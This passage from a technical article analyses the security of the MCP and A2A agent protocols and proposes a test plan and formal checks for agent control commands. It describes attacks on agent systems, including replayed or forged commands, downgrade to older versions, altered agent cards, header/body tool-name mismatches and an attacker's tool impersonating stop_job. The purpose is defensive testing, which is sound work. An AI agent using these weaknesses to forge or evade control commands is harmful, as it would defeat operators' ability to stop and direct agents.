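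Neither protocol was designed as a control plane. In MCP, a client sends requests and a server answers them, and the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the server's ability to send its own requests. A controller that acts as the server therefore can't push "stop job 42" to A17 and has to wait for A17's next request. If A17 is the server and offers a stop_job tool, the controller can call it at any time, but then each of the 500 agents has to accept incoming connections.

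### What MCP and A2A require

| Protection | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Required for the server that issues tokens, and for tool servers that use MCP's authorization rules | Required in production |
| Client authentication | Optional | Required, by whatever method the server declares |
| Mutual TLS | Not part of the core rules | Optional |
| Signatures on messages | Absent | Absent, though an agent can sign its public description |
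| Replay protection | Absent for ordinary requests, recommended for one field | Left to implementers |

Authorization is optional in MCP, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A server that uses it accepts a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The server must check that the token was issued for that server, so a token stolen from one tool server doesn't work at another. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes tying tokens to a private key that the client keeps, so that a thief who copied a token couldn't use it without the key.

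The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explicitly require HTTPS (web traffic over TLS) for the server that issues tokens. For the tool server, the requirement comes from a general rule in OAuth, the framework behind the tokens, which MCP adopts by reference. A tool server without authorization therefore falls outside that rule.

A2A is stricter. Version 1.0 requires HTTPS in production and requires servers to authenticate every request, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol*. It only recommends ("SHOULD") that clients check the server's certificate, and a client that doesn't is open to a man-in-the-middle attack. The server lists its address, abilities and login methods in a file called an agent card. Someone who alters the card can redirect A17's calls to another host or remove the login requirement, according to AG2's *card signing*. If the card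 is signed, A17 can detect the change even when the card came from a cache or registry, where TLS no longer protects it. A2A supports signatures but doesn't enforce them, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, and they don't cover the tasks that agents then send each other. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* lists replay among the risks that implementers must handle themselves.

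### Retries, approvals and older versions in MCP

MCP's July revision made the protocol stateless, so a server needs no memory of earlier requests. This makes it simpler to run many copies of a server. If a reply is lost, though, the client must resend the request under a new request ID, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A17 can't recognise a retry by that ID, so the controller has to put its own command identifier among the tool's arguments.

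MCP also treats a closed reply stream as a cancellation. If the controller starts job 42 through a tool call and keeps the stream open, A17 should stop when the stream closes. This works only if A17 detects the closure, and an attacker who silently discards packets leaves the connection open at A17's end, perhaps for many minutes. A17 therefore still needs a lease with its own timer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses replay in one place, a value called requestState. When a server needs more information, such as a person's approval of a payment, it can send this value to the client, which returns it with the answer. The server must treat the returned value as if an attacker had written it. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that the value include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request, all protected by a MAC or similar mechanism.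 An approval for invoice 1207 then can't authorise a different invoice, but it can still authorise invoice 1207 twice before it expires. A server that makes payments must therefore also record which values it has accepted. MCP's Python kit seals and checks the value automatically, according to MCP's *request_state*.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients copy the name of the requested tool from the body of the message into a header, so that a gateway can route the request without parsing the body. If the server accepted requests in which the two names differed, an attacker could put "read_report" in the header to get past the gateway and "delete_records" in the body for the server to carry out. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to reject any mismatch. An attacker who controls the gateway can still change both names, and the server can't detect this without a signature.

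Older versions lack this check, and an attacker may be able to force their use. A client that supports several versions can try the newest first, and should fall back to an older one if it gets a 400 error with an empty body. Anyone who can answer in the server's place, such as an intruder at the gateway, can send that error. In A2A, deleting one header has a similar effect, because a request without a version number counts as version 0.3, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out. An organisation that runs both ends should turn off the older versions.

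### Published analyses against the current versions

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared the protocols A2A, ACP and CORAL on 14 kinds of vulnerability. They tested working software for ACP and CORAL but judged A2A from published literature. Their account of A2A is more favourable than version 1.0 justifies, because they describe TLS 1.3 for all communication and signatures that protect messages. Version 1.0 only recommends TLS 1.3, and the signatures it provides are for agent cards.

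Their tests are more useful. ACP let developers choose whether to sign messages, and the researchers could tamper with messages and extract data in configurations that didn't require signatures. ACP has since merged into A2A, where signing the agent card is also optional. CORAL had a sound design for checking messages and separating sessions, but its public software failed to authenticate and authorise users properly at the gateway, a flaw that reading the specification would not have revealed.

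In their February 2026 threat model, Anbiaee and colleagues rate the likelihood and impact of threats to MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and ANP, during creation, operation and update. These ratings are judgements, but the paper also includes measurements of one risk, that an agent connected to several MCP servers runs a tool from the wrong one. If a legitimate server and an attacker's server both offer a tool called stop_job, an agent that chooses by name alone may call the attacker's. The July revision of MCP ties tokens to a particular server, but the risk remains because the revision doesn't require anyone to sign a tool's definition.

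*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP. One entry is that the protocol doesn't require authentication between client and server, which is still true. Another covers replay and session hijacking, because MCP sessions have no nonce and aren't bound to a token. That entry needs revision because MCP no longer has sessions, but replay remains possible because ordinary requests still carry no nonce. *MCP-38* says it includes only threats with evidence of a successful attack, but the one source it names for this entry is a list of core risks from a company, Reco AI.

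### MCPS and Microsoft's handshake

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding signatures and replay protection to MCP. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif posted the first version on 14 March 2026 and the second on 21 August. Both are labelled "Standards Track", which describes the author's aim, and the IETF has not endorsed either.

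Each agent gets a "passport", a certificate-like credential that ties its public key to a name and to the address of one server. The agent then signs four values for every message:

- a hash of the MCP message
- a nonce of 16 random bytes
- the passport's identifier
- the time.

The receiver rejects messages older than 300 seconds, but allows another 60 seconds for inaccurate clocks. It remembers nonces for at least the full 360 seconds, so at 10 commands a second its replay cache would hold about 3,600 entries. Messages have no expiry time of their own, so an attacker who withholds "stop job 42" can deliver it up to six minutes late. An operator can shorten the 300-second limit to 30 seconds.

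This would stop the basic forgery, alteration and replay attacks, but several details need attention from anyone who implements it:

- **Recipient.** The signature doesn't name the recipient. The passport does so indirectly, because a server must reject a passport made out to another address. But only the host and port count as the address, so if A17 and A18 share a gateway's address, A18 will accept a command meant for A17.
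- **Simultaneous copies.** The receiver looks up the nonce in step 4 of the checks but records it only in step 10, which should therefore also refuse a nonce that is already there.
- **Fast clocks.** If a sender's clock is 60 seconds ahead, its message stays acceptable for 420 seconds after it arrives. A receiver that deletes the nonce 360 seconds after arrival leaves a minute in which a replay succeeds. Deleting nonces according to the time in the message, as the draft also recommends, closes the gap.
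- **Shared nonces.** The cache stores the nonce without the sender, so another agent can block a waiting command by using its nonce first.
- **Missing signatures.** Software that doesn't support MCPS ignores the signature. A server that accepts ordinary MCP messages as well will therefore obey a command from which an attacker has removed it, so the server must set a minimum level of trust.

MCPS also uses only ECDSA, so it would need a new version before it could use post-quantum signatures.

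Microsoft's *ADR 0009* (2025) describes the Agent Governance Toolkit's handshake, in which one agent signs another's nonce. The handshake already had a nonce that tied each response to its challenge, and the July 2025 decision added a second, optional nonce as evidence of freshness. A caller that doesn't ask for the second nonce may receive a stored result.

The handshake establishes who is at the other end, but a command such as "stop job 42" still needs its own signature and nonce. The toolkit doesn't yet support freshness by timestamp or epoch, so a controller that needs fresh evidence from 500 agents must run 500 handshakes. The toolkit lets third parties vouch for an agent, but their endorsements are unsigned, so they are only as trustworthy as the registry that stores them. The design follows the IETF's RATS architecture, but it is one company's choice for its own software, not a standard.

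### A test plan

To test a link like the one in the example, an operator needs two agents, a controller that runs on two servers, a copy of the customer database, and a program that can read and change messages in the queue. Replaying encrypted records on the network tests only TLS, which will reject them, so the tester must also insert copies of messages at the gateway and the queue, where TLS no longer protects them.

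The first test should send an ordinary command that has to succeed, because an agent that rejects everything would pass most of the other tests. Each later test should change only one thing about a valid message. If the tester sends A17's command to A18 after it has expired, A18 rejects it because it has expired, and the tester doesn't learn whether A18 checks the recipient. The agents should log the reason for each rejection, and the tester needs a test signing key to make messages that are correct in every other respect. The tester should judge the outcome from the database, since A17's report may be wrong.

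| Action | Correct response | What a wrong response reveals | Defence under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart job 42, then resend the recorded stop command before it expires | A17 rejects it and the job keeps running | A17 doesn't record nonces | Replay cache |
| Send 1,000 commands, each as two simultaneous copies | A17 carries out each command once | A17 looks up and records the nonce in separate steps | Replay cache |
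| Crash A17 just after it accepts a command, restart it and resend the command | A17 rejects it | The cache was only in memory, and A17 doesn't allow for its loss | Replay cache |
| Send A17's command to A18, unchanged and then with A18 as the recipient | A18 rejects both | Unchanged: A18 ignores the recipient field. Changed: the signature doesn't cover it | Signature |
| Copy A17's payment request to the controller's second server | The second server rejects it | The servers don't share a cache | Replay cache |
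| Attach the command's signature to "stop job 43" | A17 rejects it | The signature doesn't cover the body, or A17 doesn't compute the body's hash | Signature |
| In epoch 12, sign a new command marked epoch 9 | A17 rejects it, including after a restart | A17 ignores epochs or doesn't save the latest one | Epochs |
| Hold a lease reply for 20 seconds, then block all later ones | A17 stops 30 seconds after it sent the request | A17 starts its timer when the reply arrives | Lease |
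| Silently discard every packet to and from A17 | A17 stops when its lease expires | A17 waits for the connection to close | Lease |
| Set A17's clock back an hour and resend an hour-old command | A17 rejects it | A17 has deleted the nonce and trusts its clock | Replay cache |
| Pose as the controller with a certificate from an unknown authority, then with A18's | A17 ends both handshakes | Unknown authority: certificate checks are off. A18's: A17 doesn't check the name | TLS |
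| Connect to the controller without a certificate | The controller refuses | It requests certificates but doesn't require them | Mutual TLS |
| Remove TLS 1.3 from A17's offer; separately, answer an MCP request with an empty error 400 | The connection fails | One end still accepts an older version | Version limits |
| Discard three acknowledgements of "raise the limit by 1" | The limit rises from four to five | A17 treats each retry as a new command | Command identifier |
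| Record encrypted traffic and train a classifier to find stop commands | It does no better than guessing | Sizes or timing still give the commands away | Padding and constant-rate sending |

An unmodified MCP server would probably fail the first of these tests, because a stateless server has no record of what it has already done.

Some faults appear only occasionally, so the number of attempts matters. If a fault never occurs in n independent attempts, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand simultaneous pairs without a double execution therefore show that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would cause one. An attacker who can try a million times could succeed even if the rate were much lower, so the tester should also read the code to confirm that A17 checks and records the nonce in one step.

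The classifier test needs similar care. Suppose the tester collects 400 recordings from days and jobs that the classifier has never seen, half of them with a stop command. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and luck alone would usually keep the score within

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 5 percentage points

of that. A score of 54% is therefore weak evidence of a leak, while 60% is strong evidence. Even a score of 50% shows only that this classifier failed, and an observer with a better one or more data might succeed.

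### What formal tools can prove

Tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. ProVerif and Tamarin, two free programs for analysing protocols, search for others. The user describes the messages, the checks at each end and the property that should hold. The program then searches everything a Dolev-Yao attacker could do, with any number of agents, commands and repetitions, for a way to violate that property.

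A model of the stop command can be very small. The controller makes a new nonce n, signs command c for agent A, and the model records the event Sent(A, c, n). An agent takes any message from the network, checks it, and the model records Accepted(A, c, n). The property has two parts:

```
Whenever Accepted(A, c, n) happens at time i:
  1. Sent(A, c, n) happened at some time j < i
  2. Accepted(A, c, n) happens at no time other than i
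```

Part 1 rules out forgery and part 2 rules out replay. If the signature omits the recipient, the program finds a sequence in which the controller sends a command to A17 but A18 accepts it. Part 1 holds once the user adds the recipient to the signature. Part 2 still fails because the attacker can deliver the same message twice, and the user can fix this by adding a replay cache. The user can add each sequence the program finds to the test plan as a new row.

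The program may also run indefinitely without an answer, because no method can settle every such question. ProVerif needs little help from the user, but it simplifies the protocol in ways that can produce false attacks, especially where the outcome depends on stored values such as counters. Tamarin represents stored values more exactly, but an expert often has to guide it through intermediate steps.

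The analysis covers a stolen key only if the user models the theft. An attacker with the controller's current key can forge commands, so it is more useful to ask whether someone with A18's key can give orders to A17, or whether someone with the old key K3 can do so after A17 has retired it. The user should also ask for one sequence in which A17 accepts a genuine command, because a protocol that rejects everything satisfies both parts of the property. The property does not guarantee delivery, since the attacker may discard any message.

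Researchers have begun to apply these tools to agents, as Jiang and colleagues did with payment protocols. Anbiaee and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the field still lacked formal attacker models for MCP.

A proof covers only what its model includes. The usual models have no message sizes or delays, so they can't show whether an observer would recognise a stop command from its size or timing. They represent the order of events but not how many seconds pass between them, so checking that A17 stops before the controller's 30.6 seconds are up takes a separate calculation or a tool for timed systems. They also assume that signatures can't be forged, so a proof about a protocol that uses ECDSA doesn't show that ECDSA itself is secure.

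Programming errors are outside the model too. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects MCP clients to remote servers. A malicious server could run commands on the client's machine by sending a specially written address for the login page. In a model, an address is only a value that the client stores and compares, so proving the login protocol secure would not have exposed the flaw. A tester who fed the client malformed addresses might have found it.
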